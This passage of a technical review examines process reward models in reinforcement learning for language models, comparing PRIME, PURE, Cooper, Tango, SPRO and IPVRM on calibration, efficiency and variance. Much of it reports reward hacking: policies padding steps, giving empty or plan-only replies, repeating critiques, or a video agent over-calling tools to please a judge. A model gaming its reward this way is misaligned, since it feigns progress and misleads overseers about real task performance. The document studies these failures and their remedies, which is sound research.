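None of the main experiments with updated step-level reward models reports calibration during training. Cui and colleagues track accuracy on pairs of right and wrong rollouts, *RL Tango* tracks the F1 of the verifier's final verdicts, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tracks accuracy.

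Research on PRM calibration mostly concerns fixed PRMs that guide a deployed language model. Calibrated predictions are useful there for deciding how many answers to generate. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, 11 attempts are enough for a 90% chance of at least one right answer. If the PRM predicted 50% instead, four attempts would seem enough, but they would give only a 59% chance.

Park and colleagues found that standard corrections such as temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same constant, were not enough for PRMs. They instead generated several continuations from each prefix and retrained the PRM's final layer to predict quantiles of the success probability. A developer can then use a cautious estimate, such as the 10% quantile, rather than an average. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) estimates quantiles with conditional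 optimal transport, which keeps them in the right order. For PRMs that already ranked responses reliably, this improved calibration substantially over both the original scores and quantile regression.

Generating new continuations for every training iteration would bring back the labelling work that implicit PRMs avoid. Measuring calibration can take much less computation, because the answer checker has already marked the rollouts. The training program could pick one random prefix from each rollout, group the prefixes by predicted chance of success, and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its rollouts that were correct. One PRIME iteration would provide 1,024 prefixes, which the program would have to score before updating the PRM on their labels. It would also have to include the prompts that the filter discards, since removing them changes the success rates.

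## What policies exploit, and what updating does about it

Several groups have trained policies on step scores until training failed and recorded what the policies wrote. Most of the exploits result from the formula that turns step scores into returns.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a wrong solution scores of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6, which add up to 1.0. If the policy appends two harmless remarks that score 0.8 each, the total rises to 2.6, although the solution is no better. The remarks also offset the penalty for the mistake, raising the return of the faulty step from −0.6 to +1.0.

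In an early case, described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO, adding the scores of a frozen PRM to the outcome reward. The policy generated more and more steps, many of which eventually contained only a word or an emoji. One response about the tenth term of a sequence began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. The nonsense near the end scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but these scores were still positive, so every extra step increased the return. The total return reached 146, whereas a right answer added only 5 points at the weights in their training settings.

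The policy solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training on outcome rewards alone. With the PRM's scores added, its accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data and fell further later. Adding an ORM's score instead left accuracy at 30.6%.

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two remedies that leave the PRM unchanged. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces positive results with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.2 gets -0.5, so extra steps can't raise the total. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and gives the last step no process reward. The later scores then cancel, so each step before the last has a return equal to its own score plus the outcome reward, however many steps follow.

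Delta still slightly rewards the policy for delaying the end of a solution, because a step earns its score only if another step follows. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, since no clipped score is above zero. Training with both methods stayed stable and reached 31.4%, which is not a clear gain over the 30.6% from outcome rewards alone. A fixed penalty per step was less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, some kinds of repetition still earned a higher return than the correct solution.

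### Plans without solutions

Summing step rewards can also make a policy favour one part of a response over another. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first three steps plan the solution and the next six carry it out, with mistakes. Under summed rewards, the planning steps had returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps had negative returns. The PRM had scored one of those six at 0.90, but the mistakes after it made its return negative.

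An update on this response makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. Many such updates train the policy to plan and then stop. When asked to evaluate a sum of trigonometric terms, one trained policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use, but never calculated the value.

### Basing the reward on the worst step

PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, replaces the sum with a minimum. If the steps have scores r_1, …, r_n and step w has the lowest, the return from step t is

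G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w.

The steps before the worst one get the same score as it does because they led to it, and the steps after it get zero. The two formulas give these returns, without the baseline, for the padded solution above.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Return from the sum | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
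| Return from the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The two extra steps no longer help. To avoid rewriting the training program, PURE first transforms the scores and then adds them up as usual:

r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T).

Low scores get large weights, and a small T concentrates the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, step 3 gets almost all the weight.

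Their PRM was trained on the human labels in PRM800K and then kept frozen. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy on five problem sets had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding outcome rewards on a tenth of the training problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, the same policy trained stably for more than 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on the five sets for three starting models.

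| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| PRM only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Answer checks only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM, minimum, with answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

These results come from the best saved checkpoint of each run, which matters most for the PRM-only runs. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B run began to exploit the PRM at step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose. A developer without an answer checker would have seen only the rising reward.

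The mixed reward's 5-point lead over answer checks alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile, because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. Without AMC23, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points on that model but stays above 3 points on the other two.

### Responses that stop early

Scoring a response by its lowest step reward removes the reward for padding, but it creates an incentive to write less, because another step can never raise the minimum and may lower it. The policies trained only on PRM rewards eventually wrote replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. A PRM of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't penalize a harmless first line for being the whole response. Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable when such a PRM is the only source of reward.

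Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's code to compare their unsupervised PRM with an otherwise identical one trained on human labels. With the human-labelled PRM, a Qwen2.5-7B policy collapsed to empty or nearly empty responses at around iteration 30. With the unsupervised PRM, the collapse came at around iteration 100 and was milder, with the policy writing one correct opening step and then stopping. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it only stated the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and the PRM scored this 0.99.

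Two Qwen2.5-Math policies trained for all 532 iterations on the unsupervised PRM's scores without any sign of hacking, whereas the human-labelled PRM failed with both. The exploit therefore isn't inevitable in a run of that length.

To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised learning on labels that the unsupervised PRM had produced. The policy no longer gave empty responses, but it learned to write its whole solution as a single long step. They conclude that the pattern of the labels determines the type of exploit more than the training method does. A solution written as one step gets one score, while a ten-step solution gets ten, so the single step has fewer chances of receiving a low score. The example they print is a correct solution, so this exploit is less harmful than an empty reply, but it defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

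A badly chosen baseline can produce the same behaviour. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the other responses' average reward per step at every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total process reward of 0.5. After the subtraction, the one with a single step gets 0.4 and the one with ten steps gets −0.5. The policy learned to avoid the blank lines that mark the end of a step. PRIME's per-token baseline has the same kind of length effect, which PURE avoids by averaging over a fixed maximum length.

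In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on AIME competition problems using only a PRM's scores as the reward. The scores became nearly perfect (above 0.9), while accuracy stayed below 4%. The low accuracy alone doesn't show that training damaged the policy, which started from a general 1.5-billion-parameter model that could probably solve few AIME problems anyway. Policies trained with Skywork's PRM, using the last step's score as the reward, produced elaborate but flawed reasoning. Those trained with Qwen's PRM, using the lowest step score, produced very short text that avoided errors by having little content.

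### Exploits of written judgements

Policies can also exploit reward models that write out their reasoning. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used generative verifiers as rewards and found policies that appended an already solved problem, inflated the number of steps, or wrote everything as one step. Adding steps can raise one of their rewards because 40% of its weight goes to the share of steps that the verifier marks correct. If a five-step solution has one wrong step, adding five trivial correct steps raises that share from 4/5 to 9/10. Their format check requires exactly one answer with nothing after it, which prevents policies from appending a second problem.

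*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that exploited a judge scoring its individual turns. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The judge rewarded inspection and reflection, so the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of turns before it produced a result. The remedy was to reduce the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 with outcome rewards alone.

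Unlike those two reward models, MetaRM was updated during training, but the policy still exploited it. Wang and colleagues, who refitted MetaRM on human critiques, report that in long runs the judge they were training repeated identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. An earlier version of the reward measured only how many of the human critique's points the judge covered, so the judge wrote as many critiques as it could.

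Refitting could not fix the repetition because the fault was in the labels. The comparison with the human critique gave repetitive critiques high marks, and MetaRM learned to predict those marks. The researchers instead changed the comparison prompt so that the language model first checks for repeated arguments.

### Cooper: updating an outcome reward model

The clearest test of updating as a defence concerns an outcome reward model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems. The reward came from VerifyRM, a learned model that reads the problem, the reference answer and the response, and estimates whether the response is correct. VerifyRM stayed frozen in one run and was updated at every training step in another.

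With the frozen reward model, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120. The training reward rose to nearly 1.0 at the same time, which shows that the policy had found responses that VerifyRM wrongly accepted. The paper's results table lists 29.7% for this run, well below the 54.6% before training. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and the policy finished at 58.05%.

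| Reward for the 1.5B policy | MATH-500 (%) | Average of five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Rule-based answer check | 57.6 | 57.5 |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.7 | 29.2 |
| Updated VerifyRM (Cooper) | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The averages for the untrained policy and the frozen model are recalculated from the five scores because the paper's averages, 54.9% and 38.9%, do not match those scores. The smaller Llama policy showed the same pattern. In both cases, updating prevented a collapse in performance, but the resulting policies scored only about half a point higher than those trained with the plain rule.

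Cooper gets its labels from that rule, a program called Math-Verify that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. On a test set, 96% of the responses it accepted were right, but it accepted only 63% of the right responses, because it often failed to recognise answers in an unusual format. Hong and colleagues therefore trust its acceptances and do not use its rejections as labels for the policy's rollouts. At each step, the program builds a pair of responses to a problem as follows:

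1. It picks one of the policy's rollouts that the rule accepts.
2. It asks an assistant model to rewrite that rollout so that it ends in a wrong answer.
3. It checks that the rule rejects the rewritten version, and tries again if not.
4. It trains VerifyRM to score the original above the rewritten version.

The policy did not write the wrong responses in these pairs, so the updates do not directly train VerifyRM on the responses it wrongly scores highly. They may still help correct its preference for certain wording. If the policy has picked up a phrase that VerifyRM scores highly, and the phrase also occurs in right responses, the assistant will often copy it into the wrong version. VerifyRM then has to tell the two versions apart by their answers and learns to ignore the phrase.

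Cooper depends on the policy still getting some answers right. If the rule accepts none of the rollouts for a problem, VerifyRM has no pair to learn from for that problem, but its scores still train the policy. Cooper could therefore stop correcting its reward model when a collapse is well under way. This did not happen in the reported runs, where VerifyRM's accuracy on a separate test set stayed near 89.7%.

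### What new outcome labels can correct

Refitting can correct a high score on a response with a wrong answer, because the outcome label marks the response as incorrect. Empty replies, plans without solutions and single opening steps all fail the answer check, so refitting should lower their scores. Cheng and colleagues used a frozen PRM, but they list repeatedly training it alongside the policy as an essential next step.

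Outcome labels are less useful when bad reasoning reaches a right answer, because the label then raises the score of the whole response, including its mistakes. The harm depends on how often the bad reasoning succeeds. If a faulty step leads to the right answer in one rollout out of ten, the PRM still learns from the other nine to score it low. If a shortcut nearly always works, such as guessing a formula from the first few terms of a sequence, few labels will count against it. Outcome labels also don't penalize padding after a correct solution.

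Stronger verifiers also have this problem when they know the answer. Rahman and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter language model the reference answer and had it label solution steps. They report that the model accepted flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers and rejected sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. PRMs trained on those labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 67.5 for PRMs trained on labels that the same model produced by majority vote without seeing the answer.

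Refitting also copies the answer checker's mistakes. In Math-Verify's test, 28% of the responses it rejected were right. A PRM that learned from those rejections would penalise unusual but valid ways of writing an answer. A wrong response that the checker accepts is more dangerous, because the outcome reward and the updated PRM both encourage it.

Cheng and colleagues describe a collapse that involved a similar blind spot. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PURE, doubled the weight of the process rewards, and kept answer checks on a tenth of the problems. Until step 360, only wrong responses were highly repetitive. At step 361, long and repetitive responses that the checker marked correct began to appear. Training had collapsed by step 365, which took only five updates because each step made one.

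The answer checker evaluates only the final answer, so it could not penalize the repetition. The PRM could have, but its training data contained no similar examples. When Cheng and colleagues gave zero reward to correct responses with a lot of repeated text, the policy learned to repeat itself in different words and training still collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the repetitive correct responses, and the timing is consistent with that. But wrong responses also became longer and more repetitive after step 361, so the repetition in correct responses may have been partly a symptom of the collapse.

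It is unclear whether refitting the PRM would have prevented this, and no run tested it. From step 361 on, labels of "correct" would have trained the PRM to score repetition highly. But before that, repetitive responses were all wrong, so a PRM updated on outcomes throughout training might already have scored repetition low.

An exploit can also spread quickly between reward model updates. Suppose it appears in 1% of rollouts and each policy update triples its odds. It then appears in 8% of rollouts after two updates, 21% after three and 71% after five. Tango updates its verifier once per three policy updates, so the exploit could grow from 1% to 21% of rollouts between verifier updates. PRIME updates its PRM in every iteration, which gives the exploit less time to spread. But 1% of PRIME's 1,024 rollouts is only about ten examples. One small update on them may not lower the exploit's score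 enough, and larger updates can destabilise training.

### How much protection comes from the outcome reward

PRIME and Tango both include the answer checker's score when computing the policy's advantage. If they resist hacking, that score may be part of the reason, but how much it helps depends on its size relative to the step rewards. In the padding example from Gao, Xu and colleagues, a right answer earned 5 and the padded steps earned 146, so the score for correctness was too small to offset the reward for padding. Tango limits the sum of its step rewards to between −1 and +1 and reduces their weight during training.

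Checking a tenth of the answers provides little protection on average. In Gadetsky and colleagues' runs, the human-labelled PRM gave empty replies about 0.65. Marking a tenth of the answers 1 or 0 adds only 0.07 to the average reward of a policy that solves 70% of problems, so honest solutions would need an average PRM score above 0.58 to receive more reward than an empty reply. Adding the checks did not reliably delay hacking in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, and in one comparison with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, hacking came earlier. Cheng and colleagues had found the same proportion of checks effective, but with a different PRM. The later experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues used three runs for each combination of policy and reward, so they are stronger evidence.

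Giving the process reward only for right answers does not prevent a policy from gaining reward while losing accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' reward, with λ = 1, a wrong choice scores 0 and a right choice scores 1, or 2 if its critique also matches the human one. If 80% of choices are right and 40% of those have matching critiques, the average reward is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. If repetition raises the matching share to 80% while accuracy drops to 75%, the average rises to 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35.

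To separate the two kinds of protection, researchers would have to vary both the updating and the outcome reward. The table arranges the existing results by these two factors.

| | No checker's mark in the policy's reward | Checker's mark in the policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | Collapse with frozen VerifyRM (Hong and colleagues); late hacking with the minimum (Cheng and colleagues); no collapse with a written verdict (Rahman and colleagues) | Collapse with summed step scores (Gao, Xu and colleagues); stable with Clip and Delta |
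| Updated reward model | Stable with updated VerifyRM (Hong and colleagues) | PRM stayed accurate in PRIME; repetition with MetaRM (Wang and colleagues) |

Cooper comes closest to isolating the effect of updating. Neither of its VerifyRM runs adds the rule's mark to the policy's reward, so the difference between 29.7% and 58.1% comes from the updates. But VerifyRM takes the reference answer as input and learns from the responses the rule accepts, so information about the right answer still reaches the policy through it. VerifyRM also scores whole responses, and the result may not hold for step scores, which give a policy more to exploit.

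Cui and colleagues compared step scores from a frozen and an updated EurusPRM, with the checker's mark already part of the reward. Their comparison shows what updating adds to the mark, but not whether updating would be enough without it. Tango's letter-joining experiment has the same limitation.

The results with frozen models show that neither updating nor a checker's mark is always necessary. The verifier in Rahman and colleagues' best run was frozen and had no access to the answers, yet the policy averaged 47.4% on six sets of problems, up from 34.5% before reinforcement learning. The reward was a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, so the policy could not increase its reward by adding steps. The Clip and Delta results are consistent with this, since the same kind of frozen PRM was harmful only when its scores could add up without limit.

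A direct test for step scores would use PRIME to train one policy on the updated PRM's scores alone and another on those scores plus the checker's marks, then repeat both runs with the PRM frozen. In the updated runs, the checker would still label the rollouts used to update the PRM, so the first policy would learn about right answers only through the PRM.

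## Sample efficiency and variance against outcome-only rewards

Even an accurate, stable step-level reward model is worth the extra computation only if the policy learns more from it than from final answers alone. Three comparisons matter, and researchers often conflate them: step rewards against outcome rewards, an updated reward model against a frozen one, and results at equal compute against results at equal training steps. A method that does better at equal training steps can do worse at equal compute if each training step takes more computation.

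### PRIME's own comparison

Cui and colleagues trained their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with PRIME and, separately, with leave-one-out advantages based only on the answer checker's marks. The outcome-only run lasted 240 steps. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, or about 96, hence the claim that it is 2.5 times as sample-efficient. Its final training reward was 6.9% higher. This figure does not measure test performance, although the paper's introduction presents it as an improvement on challenging math problems.

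The test scores, in per cent, show a smaller advantage.

| Test set | Before RL | Outcome only, step 240 | PRIME, step 80 | PRIME, step 160 | PRIME, step 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 |
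| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 25.6 | 27.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 41.0 |

At step 240, PRIME's average score is 2.9 points higher than the average with outcome-only rewards, based on the seven outcome-only scores in the paper, which average 38.1%. The paper gives that average as 36.9%, which would make the lead 4.1 points. Training with outcome rewards alone improved on the starting model by about three quarters as much as PRIME did.

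The correction matters even more for sample efficiency, because PRIME seems to have reached an average of 36.9% by step 80 but was still below 38.1% at step 160. Linear interpolation between its averages at steps 160 and 240 puts it at 38.1% at about step 189, a reduction of only about a fifth in the number of steps. Three checkpoints are too few to measure the reduction precisely, but they give little support for a factor of 2.5 on test problems.

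Cui and colleagues continued PRIME to step 592, where it averaged about 44%. They stopped the outcome-only run at step 240, so it is unknown whether the gap would have grown or closed.

They also added PRIME's step rewards to three other ways of computing advantages. The table shows average accuracy at step 240, with the outcome-only RLOO figure corrected as above. The last column leaves out AIME, where a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

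| Method | Outcome only (%) | With PRIME (%) | Gain without AIME (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO (leave-one-out) | 38.1 | 41.0 | 3.3 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | 2.1 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | 3.6 |

PRIME beat outcome-only rewards in all four pairs of runs, which is better evidence than any single pair, but the size of the gain is less certain. With GRPO, about half of it came from solving two more AIME problems, and accuracy fell on Minerva Math and LiveCodeBench. The choice of advantage formula mattered about as much as the step rewards, since outcome-only RLOO did slightly better than REINFORCE or GRPO with PRIME.

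Base models trained with PRIME, without fine-tuning first, overtook Qwen's own instruction-tuned models within 32 training steps at 7 billion parameters and 16 steps at 32 billion. Cui and colleagues compare these runs with Qwen's models and with PRIME's fine-tuned starting point, but not with outcome-only training from the same base models. It is therefore unclear whether step rewards caused the fast start or made the 7-billion-parameter model level off after about 50 training steps.

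### Dense rewards without updating

A fixed reward model can also speed up training. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues (2024) reward each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a right answer. They trained a verifier to predict this change and kept the verifier fixed during reinforcement learning. They report five to six times the sample efficiency of outcome reward models and an accuracy gain of more than 6%.

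"Rewarding Progress" scores each step by how much it changes the chance of success under a second policy, called the prover. If the prover were the current policy, the changes from any step onwards would add up to the final outcome minus the chance of success before that step. That is an outcome reward with a baseline, so the average update would be the same as with outcome-only rewards. A different prover can add information, for example by showing that a step makes the problem easier for a somewhat stronger solver.

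Dense rewards can therefore help without updating, so comparing PRIME with outcome-only training does not isolate the effect of updating. Cui and colleagues argue that it does, because PRIME's reward model starts as a copy of the reference model. If they froze that copy, every token would score zero and the run would be outcome-only training. But this compares an updated reward model with one that was never trained as a reward model. A better control would be a reward model trained for the first 50 or 100 steps and then frozen.

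Their experiment with the pretrained EurusPRM comes closer, and the policy did better when they updated the reward model. The IPVRM experiment on Llama-3.2-1B also started from a trained reward model, but updating it beat freezing it only after the researchers corrected for unbalanced labels.

### Reruns of PRIME and gains from newer methods

Two groups with competing methods have rerun PRIME and compared it with GRPO trained on outcome rewards. Wu and colleagues, who developed SPRO, used both the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math model as Cui and colleagues and a Llama model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, which introduced IPVRM, covers four smaller or newer models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The two papers use different test sets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

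| Policy | Before RL | GRPO, outcome only | PRIME | SPRO | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned (Wu) | 27.6 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Wu) | 20.4 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 22.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 35.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
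| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

PRIME beat outcome rewards on all three Qwen models, by 0.7 to 1.1 points, and fell slightly behind on all three Llama models. The gains on Qwen are smaller than those Cui and colleagues found with RLOO. The Llama results are weak evidence against step rewards, because outcome rewards hardly improved those models either. If a policy rarely solves the training problems, both it and its reward model have few successes to learn from.

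IPVRM did better. With GRPO, it beat outcome rewards by 1.8 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 2.8 on Qwen3-8B. The full method adds DistRL, which also updates likely tokens that the policy did not pick, and this raised the gains to 2.2 and 4.2 points. On the Llama models, the full method gained only about half a point. With Llama-3.2-3B, outcome rewards gave the best score on MATH-500, at 29.8% compared with 26.6% for the full method. The full method's small overall lead on that model came from the other four test sets.

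SPRO's lead over GRPO was much larger in Wu and colleagues' experiment than in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-Math model for 432 steps, and SPRO beat GRPO by 4.3 points. (The 12.9% in their abstract is a relative gain on a different group of test sets, where accuracy rose from 34.2% to 38.6%.) *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* reported that SPRO led by 0.8 and 1.8 points on the Qwen models and by 0.2 on the smaller Llama model, but trailed by 1.2 points on the larger Llama model.

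This comparison between PRIME and SPRO is also somewhat useful because the researchers who ran it developed neither method. SPRO has the policy score itself instead of updating a separate reward model, yet it did better on three of the four models. Refitting a PRM in every iteration therefore did not reliably give better results.

Wu and colleagues also tested SPRO outside mathematics and programming. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 128 steps to give helpful and harmless answers, using a learned reward model instead of the answer checker. On 300 prompts, GPT-4o preferred SPRO's answer 64% of the time and GRPO's 17% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. The gap is larger than in mathematics, but it is based on one judge's preferences, which may reflect style as well as quality.

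Results differ between laboratories by more than most of these gains. On OlympiadBench, PRIME scored 41.5% after 320 steps in Cui and colleagues' run but 29.0% after 432 steps in Wu and colleagues' rerun, which used the same starting model and training data. GRPO also scored lower in the rerun, at 30.7% compared with 36.6%, so something in the rerun's setup lowered the scores of both methods.

### Tango's gains

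*RL Tango* reports the largest improvements over outcome-only training. All runs in the table lasted 200 policy updates. The mathematics column is an average over five test sets, and the last column is an average over four tests covering logic, code, common sense and tables.

| Method | Mathematics, outcome only (%) | Mathematics, with Tango (%) | Other reasoning, outcome only → Tango (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
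| GRPO | 37.0 | 46.1 | 57.6 → 61.1 |
| RLOO | 37.2 | 46.7 | 57.4 → 61.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1 | 46.9 | 57.0 → 61.6 |

REINFORCE++ is a variant that normalises rewards over the whole batch. The gains are similar with all three methods and also appear outside mathematics, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

Small test sets inflate the mathematics average somewhat. With GRPO, Tango solved two more problems on AIME 2024, six more on AMC 2023 and three more on AIME 2025, where the reported doubling of accuracy is a rise from three correct answers to six. These three sets contain 100 problems in total but account for 60% of the average. On the two larger sets, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the gains were about 7 points each, still well above those in the other papers.

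The researchers also reran PRIME, and it averaged 44.8% on the same five mathematics sets, compared with 49.5% for Tango after 300 policy updates. Seven problems on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 account for most of that gap. PRIME's average was well above the 37.0% for GRPO after 200 updates, though the PRIME run may have been longer. The rerun supports PRIME, and the researchers had no reason to overstate its results.

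### Whether the savings survive a count of compute

Refitting PRIME's reward model makes each training step longer. By Cui and colleagues' timings, 96 steps with PRIME take about 18 hours and 240 steps with outcome rewards take 35 hours, so PRIME's 2.5-fold advantage in steps shrinks to about 1.95-fold in time. PRIME needs about 189 steps, or 36 hours, to match the outcome-only run's test scores, so by that measure it saves no time.

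Wu and colleagues' implementation of PRIME is much slower, which reverses even the result for training rewards. At that speed, 96 PRIME steps would take 28 hours, while 240 of their GRPO steps would take 18 hours. Whether PRIME saves time therefore depends partly on the training software.

Tango's claimed 3.3-fold saving comes from matching 200 steps of GRPO after 60 policy updates, a count that leaves out the verifier. *RL Tango* uses five rollouts per prompt, so if the batch size of 256 counts prompts, the GRPO run generates 256,000 solutions. Tango's 60 policy updates, 20 verifier updates and 40 warm-up updates together require about 92,000 solutions and 154,000 written judgements. If a judgement is about as long as a solution, the two runs generate nearly the same amount of text. Tango still makes fewer weight updates, with 120 across both models compared with 200 for GRPO.

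By the same count, Tango generated about 2.6 times as much text as GRPO, so the table of accuracies after 200 policy updates does not compare them at equal compute. A fairer test would give GRPO the extra compute for more rollouts or more steps.

SPRO is the exception because computing its scores takes almost no extra time. Wu and colleagues report that it reached GRPO's accuracy in 29% of the GPU hours GRPO used.

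Outcome-only training can also benefit from more compute. PRIME adds about 28% to the time per step, which is enough time for outcome-only training to sample roughly five rollouts per prompt instead of four. For a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the chance of getting both right and wrong rollouts would rise from 34% to 41%, so more hard problems would contribute to the update. None of these papers gives its outcome-only run this extra compute.

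### How step scores can reduce noise

Outcome rewards are noisy because the advantage of an early token depends on everything the policy writes after it. Suppose a policy can start a problem in two ways, one that leads to a right answer 60% of the time and another that leads to one 40% of the time. Each rollout returns only a 1 or a 0, so it takes about 48 rollouts from each start before the expected difference of 0.2 is twice its standard error.

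A perfect scorer would give the two starts 0.6 and 0.4 after the first step, so one rollout of each would show which is better. Even if its scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, two rollouts of each would give the same precision as 48 of each with outcome rewards.

Averaging over more rollouts reduces the scorer's random errors but not its systematic ones. If the scorer always gives the better approach 0.45 because of its wording and the worse one 0.55, more rollouts only make the policy more likely to choose the worse approach. A low-noise reward can make this bias harder to notice because the updates consistently point the same way.

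The noise and bias that a step score adds depend on how it enters the advantage. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes three standard estimators, in which V is the estimated chance of success before or after a token and r_o is the reward from the checker.

| Estimator | Advantage of a token | Noise from later tokens | Effect of errors in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | r_o − V(before) | Remains | More noise, but no bias |
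| Temporal difference (TD) | V(after) − V(before) | Removed | Bias |
| Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) | Sum of this and later TD advantages, each multiplied by λ per token of delay | Partly removed | Some bias |

The Monte Carlo estimator uses V only as a baseline, so errors in V can make the updates much noisier but leave them correct on average. If half of all prefixes have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance, a constant baseline of 0.5 gives an average squared advantage of 0.25. Accurate values reduce it to 0.09, but it rises to 0.73 if the scorer swaps the two values.

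GAE equals the Monte Carlo estimator at λ = 1 and the TD estimator at λ = 0. At λ = 0.95, a TD advantage 100 tokens later gets a weight of only 0.6%, so the estimate depends heavily on the value function V. This fits DeepSeek-AI's finding that PPO did much worse at λ = 0.95 than at λ = 1.

PRIME can have lower variance than outcome-only rewards, but its formula does not guarantee this. Noise from later tokens remains, because both the checker's mark and the PRM's score for the whole response depend on how the response continues. Subtracting the running total can reduce noise from earlier tokens, but adding the PRM's score introduces new noise.

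Adding up separately predicted step scores also amplifies the errors in imperfect process rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains. If ten scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If all ten are 0.1 too high, the sum is too high by 1, as much as the reward for a right answer.

DistRL reduces a different kind of noise, which comes from the policy's choice of a single token at each point. It considers every token that the policy gave at least a minimum probability and computes a TD score for each:

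A_TD(token) = β log( π_φ(token) / π_old(token) ),

where π_φ is the reward model and π_old is the policy that wrote the rollouts. It then weights each token's contribution by its probability under π_old. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, both enter the update in those proportions every time, instead of only the one the policy picked. This takes no extra rollouts, but it relies on scores for continuations that no one has tested. DistRL therefore keeps the outcome reward and the GAE advantage for the token that the policy did pick.

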